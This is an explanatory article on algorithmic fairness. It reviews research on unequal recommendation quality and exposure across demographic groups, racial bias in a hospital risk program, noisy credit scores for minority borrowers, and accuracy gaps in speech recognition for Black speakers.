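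People with unusual tastes also differ from one another. *Support the Underground* (Kowald, Muellner and colleagues, 2021) divided Last.fm users who listened to little mainstream music into four subgroups. The subgroups that were more open to the other subgroups' music got more accurate recommendations. One would expect this if having more useful neighbours improves recommendations, since a listener with broader tastes has something in common with more people.

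Neophytou and colleagues found that the popularity of what people watched and listened to differed between demographic groups and strongly predicted how good their recommendations were. A recommender that favours popular items can therefore disadvantage a demographic group without using any information about age or gender.

### Children among adults

Children are a useful test of whether small groups get poorer recommendations, because they are few in the data and their tastes differ from adults'. According to Ungruh (2025), people under 18 make up about 4 per cent of the users in MovieLens 1M and 8 per cent in LFM-2b, a large collection of Last.fm records. The study trained each algorithm once on everyone's listening and once on children's alone, to see how much adults affected children's recommendations. Most of the algorithms matched children's preferred genres reasonably well, but with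 some of them, adults' listening pulled the recommendations away from what children liked.

Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children Across Domains*, repeated the work on films, books and a different music dataset. Some patterns held in all three datasets, and others appeared in only one. In the music data, they had to count 17-year-olds as mainstream because there were so many. Whether a teenager belongs to a minority therefore depends on the service, and a result from one service may not apply to another.

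Matching genres is also an incomplete measure of recommendation quality. A child whose favourite genre is cartoons may get a list of cartoons and find them all boring.

### What the evidence leaves out

Most of this research concerns entertainment, and much of the data is old. Later MovieLens datasets contain no demographic information, so researchers still use ratings from around 2000. LFM-2b is no longer available, which prevented Ungruh and colleagues from repeating the original music experiment exactly. The datasets usually treat gender as binary. MovieLens 1M records age, gender, occupation and postcode, but neither it nor the Last.FM data includes race. Researchers could guess race from postcodes, but they would often be wrong. These studies therefore provide little evidence about whether Black users, for example, get worse film recommendations than white users.

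Offline tests also score a recommender on how well it predicts what people did, which is different from helping them find something they would like. If a Tamil film fan has never heard of a film she would love, it cannot be among her hidden choices, and the test will count recommending it as a mistake. This error is likely to be larger for groups whose films the service rarely showed, so the test could miss a real improvement for the people who need it.

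A group's average can also conceal large differences among its members. In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone gets equally good recommendations and approaches 1 when a few people get all the good ones. For one language-model recommender tested on MovieLens data, the index was 0.13 between groups defined by gender, age and occupation together, and about 0.7 between individuals. They report similar results with ordinary collaborative filtering.

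The figure for individuals exaggerates how badly most people were served. Only 38 per cent of users had at least one hidden film among their ten recommendations. The other 62 per cent scored zero, which alone puts the index above 0.6, but many of them may have received good suggestions that the test could not detect. The group figures are uncertain because the test had only 620 users, and the smallest of the 12 groups contained two people. Combining characteristics can reveal that older women, for example, are badly served even when women and older people on average are not, but the groups quickly become too small to be sure.

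Companies could settle many of these questions with their own records, but few have published the results. The offline film and music studies found a gender gap and Bing's audit did not, but the offline gaps could still be real. Search users type what they want, whereas a recommender has to infer it from past behaviour, so group differences in the data may matter more for recommenders. A good test would randomly assign users to different recommenders and report the results for each group. The company would also need to ask users whether they were satisfied, because clicks and viewing time can mean different things in different groups.

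### Remedies and their costs

An obvious remedy, training the recommender to keep the gap between groups small as well as to be accurate, can make recommendations worse for both groups. Suppose the software maximises average quality minus twice the gap. One version scores 0.42 for the 900 users and 0.26 for the 100, so its result is 0.404 − 2 × 0.16 = 0.084. Another scores 0.22 and 0.20, so its result is 0.218 − 2 × 0.02 = 0.178. The software will select the second version because its result is higher.

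Ekstrand and colleagues warn against using such methods just to close a gap. When a bank with a fixed sum to lend gives more to one applicant, it has less for others, but a good film recommendation for one subscriber usually takes nothing away from anyone else. (Jobs are an exception, since only a few applicants can get each one.) So there is little reason to make the better-served group's recommendations worse. Ekstrand and colleagues suggest finding where the service fails the other group, such as on a certain kind of search, and giving priority to improving it there. The drawback is that engineers working on rare searches have less time for common ones.

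Training on equal numbers of men and women, as in the 2018 study, helps find the cause of a gap but is wasteful as a permanent solution because it discards data about the larger group. Training separately for each age group has a similar drawback. When researchers tried it on Last.fm data, recommendations improved for listeners up to 18 but worsened for adults. A service could use separate models only for the groups they help, though it would have to know or guess users' ages.

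Abdollahpouri tried changing the list after the recommender produced it, so that its mix of popular and niche items came closer to what each user had chosen before. If 80 per cent of what Maya has watched is lesser-known, a list of 20 films would include about 16 lesser-known ones. The method needs no information about her age or gender. But it infers her taste from her past choices, and if the service has shown her mostly hits for years, those choices will understate her interest in lesser-known films.

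### Hiding a user's group from the software

Some researchers instead try to remove demographic information from the recommender. Newer recommenders describe each user with a list of numbers, and other software can often guess the user's gender from that list, even if nobody entered it. A model can learn to produce numbers that prevent such guesses. The aim is to make recommendations depend less on gender, which differs from making them equally accurate for men and women. This makes sense for job recommendations if past choices reflect stereotypes, but less sense if a group really has different tastes, because the software may then remove information it needs to serve the group well.

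Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026), in *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, tested whether the method has the intended effect on what users see. They measured how well a program could predict a user's gender or age group, first from the model's internal numbers and then from the list of recommendations. They used AUC, which runs from 0.5 for random guessing to 1 for perfect separation of the groups.

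The method made the recommendations for different groups more alike, but the internal score was a poor guide to how much. On MovieLens, the program could do little better than chance from the recommendations when it still scored about 0.6 from the internal numbers. Removing more information at that point would probably make the recommendations less accurate without making them more alike. Two models with the same internal score could also differ considerably in how much their recommendations revealed. Vassøy and colleagues therefore advise developers to check the recommendations directly. They did not test whether the method narrowed gaps in accuracy.

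They also found that recommendations can differ between groups even when the same rule applies to everyone. Suppose a service shows each user the most popular films they haven't seen. If most women have already watched a popular romance and most men haven't, the romance will appear on more men's lists than women's.

In *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups*, Ling and Ziani (2026) proved that a service that ignores groups can keep making poor recommendations however long it runs. In their model, users arrive one at a time, and the service learns from how much each one likes what it shows. A "group-blind" service uses no information about the person who has just arrived. Suppose two-thirds of users like only item A, one-third like only item B, and the service can show each user one item. A group-blind service can't tell the users apart, so its best option is to show everyone A.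 It will fail about 10,000 times in 30,000 visits, and more data won't lower that rate, because the data can confirm that A is more popular but can't identify which new arrivals want B.

The proof requires only that the best list for the whole population is not the best for some group. But "blind" has a stricter meaning here than in most discussions of fairness, where a film service that ignores gender can still use a subscriber's viewing history, which may show that she wants B. The result applies most directly to a bestseller list shown to everyone, or to new visitors the service knows nothing about. It does not prove that a personalised recommender needs to know anyone's race or gender.

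Using group membership is also difficult because people belong to several groups at once, and eight groups can produce up to 256 combinations. A service that learns separately about each combination will have very little data on the rare ones. Ling and Ziani tried sharing data between combinations in two simulations. Sharing worked well in the book club simulation, where they set members' tastes to an average of their clubs' tastes. In the board game simulation, where they let each combination have its own preferences, sharing generally did no better than separate learning and often did worse. A service would have to find out which simulation is closer to its own users.

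They also proved that, in the worst case, no method can push a group's average loss per visit below a minimum, which shrinks with the square root of the group's number of visits, like the random error in the Tamil film example. The minimum is higher for smaller groups because the service has had fewer chances to learn what their members like. A service could reduce the problem by asking new users to name a few favourites, which would reveal something about their tastes without asking for their age, gender or race.

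## From 2018: people and creators whom recommenders show less

A recommender affects the people it ranks as well as the people who use it. A musician or job applicant whom a service places far down its lists can lose an audience or a job, even if every user is happy with the results. Researchers usually measure this loss as exposure, the attention an item or person can expect from its positions in rankings. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, define it as

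exposure = sum over positions of (chance of appearing in that position × share of users who look there)

They illustrate it with a website that shows employers six applicants for a software job. Each applicant's relevance is the share of employers who would find that person suitable. The site lists the most relevant applicants first, and each applicant receives attention in proportion to 1/log₂(rank + 1), the same discount that NDCG uses.

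| Rank | Applicant | Relevance | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Man | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Man | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Woman | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Woman | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 6 | Woman | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The men's average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39. The women get 45 per cent less exposure (the paper's text gives 30 per cent, but its formula gives 45), although their average relevance is only 0.03 lower. Singh and Joachims note that this difference in relevance might come entirely from the 3 per cent of employers who are prejudiced against women. The ranking would then reduce the women's exposure by nearly half for all employers, including the 97 per cent without this prejudice.

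The site could instead show different lists to different employers. If half of them saw the men first and half saw the women first, each group's average exposure would be 0.55. The list's usefulness to employers, measured as the sum of relevance times exposure, would fall by about half a per cent. Singh and Joachims' method searches for the mix of lists that loses the least usefulness, and in their version of the example the loss is 0.4 per cent.

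Equal exposure can reduce usefulness more than this. If the men's relevance were about 0.8 and the women's about 0.02, alternating the lists would reduce their usefulness by about a fifth. Singh and Joachims therefore also consider making exposure proportional to relevance. In the original example, the men would get 0.56 and the women 0.54. Either rule can leave large differences within a group. With alternating lists, the first man would get 0.72 and the third man 0.43, although their relevance differs by only 0.02.

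The proportional rule depends on the quality of the relevance scores. Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023), in *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, point out that platforms usually cannot observe how much exposure someone deserves, so they rely on proxy scores. If those scores come from the clicks of prejudiced employers, allocating exposure in proportion to them will reproduce the prejudice.

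### Women's books

Books have no agreed score for merit, so researchers have compared recommendations with what people already read. Ekstrand and Kluver (2019), in *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation*, used more than 200 million ratings and other actions from Amazon and the reading sites BookCrossing and GoodReads. They looked up each book's author by name in a directory that combines records from libraries around the world, and marked the author's gender as ambiguous if the records under that name disagreed. They refused to guess gender from names or photographs, because such guesses rely on stereotypes.

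Because of this caution, the researchers could establish the author's gender for only about 60 per cent of the BookCrossing books, 35 per cent of the GoodReads books and 29 per cent of the Amazon books. Men or women may be overrepresented among the missing authors. The directory also recorded only men and women, so it left out or misclassified nonbinary authors.

Among books whose author's gender was known, women had written 23 per cent of those in the Library of Congress and 38 per cent of those on GoodReads. But 48 per cent of GoodReads users' ratings and other actions involved books by women, so these readers chose books by women more often than if they had picked from the catalogue at random.

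Ekstrand and Kluver then took 1,000 users from each source and had several common algorithms recommend 50 books to each user. When the algorithms used only which books someone had read or rated, people who read more books by women were largely recommended more books by women. On GoodReads, women wrote 45 per cent of the average user's books and between 42 and 49 per cent of the average list. When the algorithms used star ratings, the lists matched users' reading less closely and favoured books by men. The GoodReads averages fell to 36 and 40 per cent, and even someone who had read men and women equally would typically be recommended more books by men.

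Re-ranking the lists to include equal numbers of books by men and women reduced accuracy by less than 8 per cent in 18 of 20 tests. Matching each reader's own balance usually reduced accuracy less, and in some tests improved it. However, the re-ranking ignored books whose author's gender was unknown, so a list it treated as balanced might not be. For example, a list of 50 could have ten books by women, ten by men and 30 by authors of unknown gender, who might be mostly men or mostly women.

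### Women's music

A music recommender can include women in proportion to what people play and still rank them lower than men. In *Break the Loop*, Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) tested a standard collaborative filtering algorithm on the records of 112,291 Last.fm users. Women made up 25.4 per cent of the solo artists it recommended, almost exactly their share of what users had played. But on average, 6.8 artists appeared ahead of the first woman on a list, compared with 0.6 ahead of the first man.

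If a quarter of the artists were women and their order were random, the first woman would have about three men ahead of her. The algorithm therefore placed women lower than chance would, but differences between listeners could explain part of this. For example, if one listener's list of 20 alternates between women and men and another's contains only men, a quarter of the artists are women. Yet the first woman has at least ten artists ahead of her on average, because the second listener has at least 20 men ahead of the first woman. The average position alone therefore doesn't prove that the algorithm ranked women lower than each listener's taste would justify.

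The measure can also favour a recommender that is bad for most women. When Ferraro and colleagues recommended the same popular artists to everyone, a woman was usually at or near the top. But this method recommended only 336 different artists across all users, compared with 15,194 for collaborative filtering, so a few famous women gained exposure while almost all other artists lost it.

Ferraro and colleagues also interviewed nine musicians, seven of them men. The musicians generally opposed steering listeners towards particular genres, but all wanted platforms to promote women. One thought the change should be gradual, because users might otherwise dislike it and leave. Nine people are too few to represent the profession, but their answers show that some men support a remedy that could reduce their own exposure.

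The researchers tested a gradual change over 20 rounds. In each round, they moved every man down a fixed number of places, assumed that each user played the ten artists now at the top, and retrained the algorithm. Moving men down seven places raised women's share of recommendations to almost 2 percentage points above their share of users' original listening, and lowered NDCG by 4.9 per cent. Moving them down 20 places raised women's share by more than 6 points and lowered NDCG by 15 per cent. Later rounds needed less re-ranking because the algorithm had started to recommend more women by itself.

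That last result depends heavily on the assumption that listeners play whatever they are given. Bauer and Ferraro made the same assumption in a later simulation, *Strategies for Mitigating Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation*, with less encouraging results. They tried several other remedies, such as alternating women and men or moving the highest-ranked woman to the top. Each immediately gave women more exposure, but the gain did not grow over 20 rounds. Even the mildest remedy, moving one woman to the top, lowered NDCG by 13 per cent. A service that wanted a lasting change would probably have to keep re-ranking its lists.

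### What repeated recommendation does to minority tastes

Simulations like these can also show what happens when a service does nothing. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, ran three algorithms on MovieLens 1M for 20 rounds. In each round, simulated users picked films from their recommendations, preferring those near the top, and the software added these choices to their records. This feedback loop strengthened popularity bias with all three algorithms.

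Women made up 1,709 of the 6,040 users and gave about a quarter of the ratings. Over the 20 rounds, the mix of genres in women's records changed more than the mix in men's, and the two became more alike. Women's records moved towards the original average of all users, which mostly reflected men. Mansoury and colleagues think this happened because the software was more likely to recommend films that men had rated.

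Part of the difference may arise because women had rated fewer films, an average of 144 each compared with 174 for men, so the same number of new films changes a woman's record more. The simulation probably also exaggerates the drift, because simulated users chose films by their position on the list regardless of taste, while a real woman who dislikes war films can ignore them. Mansoury and colleagues stress that the drift is in recorded tastes, since nothing in the simulation changes what anyone actually likes. But a recommender relies on those records alone, so a woman whose records have drifted can expect worse recommendations.

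Recommenders can also show less of a country's own music. In *Oh, Behave!*, Lesota, Geiger and Walder (2024) simulated repeated music recommendations and found that most of the algorithms reduced the share of local artists. Over time, this most affected users in countries with little data, such as Finland. Some algorithms kept the average shares of local and American music steady but still gave users in particular countries the wrong mix.

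### The case for following users' choices

A company can answer that its recommender should reflect what users choose rather than correct their taste. This is reasonable for entertainment. Someone who loves heavy metal, a genre with few women singers, may not want a list that is half women, and a service that ignores this will lose listeners.

But the argument only applies to recommenders that follow their users' preferences, and many don't. In Ekstrand and Kluver's study, the algorithms that used star ratings recommended more male authors than readers had chosen. In *Exploring Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation* (2020), Shakespeare, Porcaro and colleagues found that collaborative filtering could exaggerate listeners' existing preference for men. When they simulated listeners who strongly preferred women, it exaggerated that preference too. The algorithms favoured whichever gender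 was more common in the data, which in practice is usually men.

Users' past choices also depend on what the service showed them. Matching each user's own balance is a sensible minimum because it respects taste and loses little accuracy, but it does not help authors whom the service has rarely shown to anyone.

The argument is much weaker for jobs, because employers, unlike listeners choosing musicians, are not free to choose staff for any reason they like. If employers click on men more often because they prefer men, a site that learns from those clicks helps them discriminate.

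### Who gets suggested as a friend

Social networks rank people when they suggest accounts to follow. They often suggest friends of friends, which favours accounts that already have many connections. People also tend to connect with others like themselves, which is called homophily. Together, these two tendencies can turn a small difference between groups into a large one.

Suppose a man has 12 followers who each have 12 followers, and a woman has 10 followers who each have 10. There are 144 two-step routes to the man and 100 to the woman. If the software suggests people in proportion to these routes, his 20 per cent lead in followers becomes a 44 per cent lead in suggestions. This assumes that his followers have more followers than hers do, which is likely if men have more followers and mostly follow one another.

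Ana-Andreea Stoica and colleagues at Columbia University studied this with data on 550,000 Instagram users from before the app began suggesting accounts. Martineau (2018) reports the results for the university in *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women*. Women held 54 per cent of the accounts. They appear to have held 48 per cent of the accounts that had likes or comments from at least ten people. Among accounts that two common algorithms would have suggested to at least ten people, women's share was 36 per cent with one algorithm and 30 per cent with the other.

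Women were the majority here, so being outnumbered does not explain their smaller share at the top. Men were 1.2 times as likely to like or comment on men's photos as on women's, while women were 1.1 times as likely to like or comment on women's photos as on men's. Men therefore gained more from their own group than women did from theirs. The Morning Paper's *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018), a summary of the study, reports that this difference remained after the researchers allowed for how much people posted.

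The gap widened towards the top. A small disadvantage can have this effect if it recurs at every level. In a hypothetical group of 540,000 women and 460,000 men, suppose that each time the required number of suggestions doubles, half of the remaining men still qualify, but only 45 per cent of the remaining women do. Women's share would fall to 41 per cent after five doublings and 29 per cent after ten. Stoica and colleagues also proved, for a model of a growing network in which people tend to connect with others like themselves (homophily), that a minority's share of connections settles below its share of the population, and lower still when an algorithm suggests some of the connections.

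The study used one set of records to calculate what the algorithms would have recommended. It did not observe real suggestions or how people responded to them. Men's photos may have been more appealing for reasons that the amount of posting does not capture. That could explain some of the original difference between men and women, but the algorithms made the difference larger.

Other networks may behave differently. In *Link recommendations*, Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues (2022) ran five algorithms for 30 rounds on artificial networks of 1,000 people, usually with a 30 per cent minority, and measured the minority's share of the most important tenth of accounts. Three of the algorithms, including one based on friends of friends and one that Twitter had proposed, mostly left this share unchanged.

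The minority lost visibility most clearly when people in both groups preferred to connect with the other group. In many of these networks the minority started with more than its proportional share of the top accounts, so some of these losses brought it closer to that share. It also lost visibility under these three algorithms when both groups strongly and equally preferred their own members, but it could gain if its preference was stronger than the majority's. A fifth algorithm, Node2Vec, which suggests people in similar parts of the network, made connections less concentrated on popular accounts. Ferrara and colleagues did not test their results on a real network and assumed that people accepted every suggestion. Their work is still a good reason not to expect the Instagram result on every network.

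### Demotion through moderation

Platforms also reduce exposure deliberately, by hiding posts or moving them down the feed when software rates them as abusive. Suppose a platform ranks posts by multiplying each one's predicted interest by 1 minus its toxicity score. Two posts with a predicted interest of 0.9 and toxicity scores of 0.1 and 0.4 get ranking scores of 0.81 and 0.54. If the toxicity score of 0.4 is too high because of the writer's dialect, the writer loses readers for a harmless post. The post then gets fewer likes, which may lower the predicted interest in the writer's next post.

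*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) documents this kind of error for African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary that many Black Americans speak. In several widely used collections of tweets that people had labelled for abuse, features of the dialect were correlated with labels such as "offensive". Classifiers trained on these collections were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English.

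Sap and colleagues tested whether the difference in flags came from the labels rather than from what people wrote. They asked people to rate tweets in the dialect and told some of the raters which dialect it was. Those raters were significantly less likely to call the tweets offensive. The classifiers had therefore learned partly from people who mistook unfamiliar language for abuse, much as the St George's program had copied its panel's decisions.

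These experiments did not measure how many readers Black users lost on any platform. Newer classifiers may use better labels, so the size of the 2019 gap is not a reliable guide to the gap in current ones. The useful test for a current classifier is to compare its false positive rate, the share of harmless posts it flags, across dialects.

### When a higher position does not help

Most of this research treats a higher position as a benefit in itself. Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022), in *Fair ranking*, argue that this misses much of what matters to the people on the list. Male and female applicants may get equal exposure, but if employers contact 10 per cent of the men they look at and 6 per cent of the women, the men will still get more interviews. Equal exposure would remove only the part of the gap that the ranking causes.

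The timing of exposure also matters. A restaurant needs customers at lunchtime, and an applicant gains nothing from appearing at the top after the employer has filled the job. Early exposure is especially valuable because the first clicks and sales raise an item's later rankings. If a service shows a new musician to nobody for a year and makes up the shortfall in the second year, it has equalised total exposure, but the musician may have given up by then. People can also exploit exposure rules, for instance by creating duplicate profiles.

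Exposure is still useful to measure despite these objections. An applicant whom no employer sees cannot get an interview, and outsiders can often see positions in a ranking when they cannot see sales or job offers. Exposure also reveals problems that accuracy alone can miss. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) notes that a system for ranking job applicants can have a high overall NDCG while systematically demoting one group.

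In a hiring experiment for *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes*, Sühr and colleagues asked 1,079 people in the United States to choose four candidates for jobs such as moving furniture, staffing events and shopping. Rankings designed to be fair improved results for the minority candidates, but the size of the improvement varied with the job and the candidates' profiles. Some participants also applied their own ideas of fairness when they chose.

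## From 2019: wrong targets and thin data in health care, credit and speech recognition

American hospitals use software to find patients who need extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed that one widely used program was passing over many sick Black patients. The program helped choose patients for care management schemes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Unlike most outside auditors, the researchers had the scores, the data behind them and the outcome that the program predicted.

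The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the scheme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3 per cent more chronic conditions than white patients, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

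The program predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year without using race, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. They usually do, but Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Less of their spending went on surgery and specialists, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, work and childcare problems, doctors' prejudices and Black patients' lower trust in the health system.

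### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

This is a target mismatch, a gap between what a system learns to predict and what matters. Suppose two patients each need 10 units of care. One gets all 10, but the other lives far from a clinic and gets only 8. The program correctly predicts costs of 10 and 8. If the hospital admits everyone with a predicted cost above 9, it admits the first patient and turns away the second, although they are equally ill.

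Greater accuracy would not change the choice, because the program's cost predictions are already correct. The second patient would score 10 only if they needed 12.5 units of care. At equal scores, the patient who gets less care is therefore 25 per cent sicker, the same pattern as in the hospital's data.

The real score was also well calibrated for cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The program would have passed the kind of test that Northpointe used to defend COMPAS. Calibration compares a score with the outcome its developer chose, so it cannot show whether the developer chose the right one. The use of rearrests raised the same doubt about COMPAS. Broward County had no independent record of the outcome that mattered, but the hospital did, because its records showed who was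 ill.

Cost was an understandable choice of target, since insurers record it for everyone and care management is partly meant to save money. A Society of Actuaries evaluation of the ten most widely used tools also judged them by how well they predicted cost. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that care management programs work mainly by preventing medical crises, and that they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Even a hospital that cared only about money might do better to predict avoidable costs rather than total costs.

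### What a different target changed

The study's best-known finding is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. Because the swaps relied on patients' actual health, which no program can know in advance, the figure is a better measure of the problem than of what a new program would achieve.

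For a more realistic estimate, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data. They changed only the target and again left out race. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 per cent.

| Target | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
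| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share. It also captured more of the illness but less of the spending.

Doctors' judgement corrected only a small part of the problem, though human review is a common safeguard in laws on automated decisions. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked patients at random from each score level. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent.

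The program's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

Finding this flaw required comparing patients' health by race. Developers of health recommenders, which suggest things like diets, exercise or treatments, seldom make such comparisons. Figueroa, Torkamaan and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Health Recommender Systems to Promote Health Equity*, write that researchers have "scarcely" tested these systems with poorer people or with racial and ethnic minorities. They cite a review of 51 systems. Developers recruited users during development for only 10 of them, and for most they did not define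 whom the system was for. The article is a viewpoint and does not measure any disparity, but it shows how little anyone knows about whether these recommendations work equally well for everyone.

### Thin credit files

A system can have the right target and still serve a group badly if it has thin data, meaning fewer or noisier records about that group. A lender wants to know who will repay, and credit scores predict roughly that. But when someone's record is short, a sensible lender gives it less weight and assumes that the person is closer to average:

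estimate = average + reliability × (score the record suggests − average)

Reliability runs from 0, for a record that is all noise, to 1, for a perfect one. Suppose the average score is 600, and two people deserve 720 and have records that suggest that score. The first has a long record with a reliability of 0.9, so the lender's estimate is 600 + 0.9 × 120 = 708. The second has a short record with a reliability of 0.6, so the estimate is 672. With a cutoff of 700, the lender accepts the first person and rejects the second. The second person would need a record that suggested about 767 to be accepted, while the first would need about 711.

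Thin data can also help people. Someone who deserves a score of 480 gets an estimate of 492 with a long record and 528 with a short one, so a lender with a cutoff of 500 would accept them only if their record was short. Thin data mainly harms good borrowers, and the harm is greatest when lenders accept only people well above the average.

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied this in the American mortgage market, using credit reports on 50 million people. They estimated race and ethnicity from names and addresses. To include rejected applicants, they checked whether people later fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans.

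A widely used credit score predicted default less well for poor and minority applicants. Its AUC, which measures how well it separates people who default from those who don't, was 7 per cent lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9 per cent lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else. Differences in what people's credit files contained explained about half of each gap. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two.

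Blattner and Nelson built a statistical model of lenders' decisions to estimate how this noise affects applicants. About 35 per cent of minority applicants got a mortgage, compared with over 50 per cent of other applicants. The model predicts that minority applicants' approval rate would rise by 8 percentage points if their scores were as precise as everyone else's, closing about half the gap. Nearly half of that rise would come from lenders no longer rejecting people who were good enough risks. The approval rate for low-income applicants would rise by only 0.8 points, partly because better information would also expose bad risks whom lenders now accept.

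The study measured directly that scores are noisier for these groups, but its estimate that this noise explains half the approval gap is less certain. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, including perfect competition among lenders and noise that follows a bell curve. The rest of the gap may reflect differences in actual default risk, which can themselves result from discrimination elsewhere, such as in hiring. The study found little sign that lenders were deliberately stricter with minority applicants. If they had been, minority applicants who only just got a loan should have defaulted less often than their white counterparts, but the rates were similar (6.9 and 6.3 per cent).

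Thin files can also perpetuate themselves. A person whom lenders reject cannot build a record of repayment, so the next lender has just as little information.

### Speech recognition in 2020

For speech recognition, the missing data are recordings. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested programs from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They used 2,141 clips from each group, matched by length and by the speaker's age and gender, and compared the programs' transcripts with human ones:

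word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

The average error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Microsoft's program was the most accurate, at 0.27 and 0.15, and Apple's was the least accurate, at 0.45 and 0.23. The averages understate how often the programs failed completely. If a transcript is useless once its error rate exceeds 0.5, the programs produced useless transcripts for 23 per cent of Black speakers' clips and 1.6 per cent of white speakers' clips.

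The programs seem to have struggled with Black speakers' pronunciation and rhythm more than with their words or grammar. The programs' vocabularies included at least 98 per cent of the words that either group used. Publicly available models that predict the next word also did better overall on the Black speakers' sentences, although they did worse on some features of African American English, such as "he a pastor". When the researchers compared 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers of the same gender and similar age had said in identical words, the error rates were still about twice as high for Black speakers. Koenecke and colleagues think the likely cause is too few recordings of Black speakers in the training data.

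The white speakers in the study all lived in California and the Black speakers in the eastern United States, so regional accents could explain part of the gap. However, errors rose with the number of dialect features in a person's speech. Black speakers in Rochester, New York, used few of these features, and their error rate was close to that of the white Californians.

These errors can harm speakers, since employers may use the software to assess interviews and courts may use it to record testimony. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that the failures made African American users feel like outsiders. Some speakers may also slow down or change their accent to be understood, which is work that other users don't have to do.

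### Current speech systems

Newer programs make far fewer errors, but the gap remains. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that anyone can download on about 26,000 recordings of Americans. The speakers all read the same set of sentences, so differences in wording could not affect the results. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group with all nine models. Their rate was significantly higher than white speakers' with every model except OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3, which had error rates of 10.25 per cent for Black speakers and 9.42 per cent for white speakers.

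Newer speech recognition models can make fewer errors for everyone and still leave a large gap between groups. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest error rate for Black speakers of any model tested, but at 8.45 per cent it was still three times the rate for white speakers, 2.79 per cent. Wav2Vec2, an older model, had the smallest ratio between the error rates of the worst- and best-served groups, but only because it did badly with everyone, getting 41.6 per cent of Black speakers' words wrong. A Black user would be better off with Qwen, so an audit should report each group's error rate as well as the ratio.

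Five of the nine models use a language model to turn sound into text. Ginjala and colleagues found no evidence that this makes the racial gap worse, even though language models learn mostly from standard written English. The design of the part that processes sound seemed to matter more.

A larger model is not always better for every group either. Whisper-large-v3 had a higher error rate for Indian accents (19.0 per cent) than the much smaller Whisper-small (17.6 per cent), because it often added words nobody had said. In one case, it turned a suggestion to "grow sea monkeys" into "go and see what happens". A mistake like this raises the word error rate about as much as a few harmless slips do. Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, therefore recommend also measuring how much of the meaning is preserved.

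Voice assistants that answer spoken questions directly have similar problems. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 got 6.2 per cent of comprehension questions wrong when the voice had a General American accent and 11.9 per cent, nearly twice as many, when it had a Mandarin one. A second commercial system showed a gap of 4.8 percentage points. The audit appears to have used synthetic voices, which make it easier to isolate the effect of accent but may not represent real speakers well.

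Real conversations are also harder to transcribe than test sentences. In recordings of home-care patients talking to nurses, the most accurate of four programs had an average error rate of 59 per cent, according to *Decoding disparities*. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) points out that a program may not support Wolof, Igbo or Haitian Creole at all, and that its error rate does not include this failure.

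Koenecke and colleagues urged companies to test for such gaps regularly and publish the results. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' disclosures. It lists the 2020 finding among the risks that the five companies did not disclose before or after they became public.

### Which remedy suits which problem

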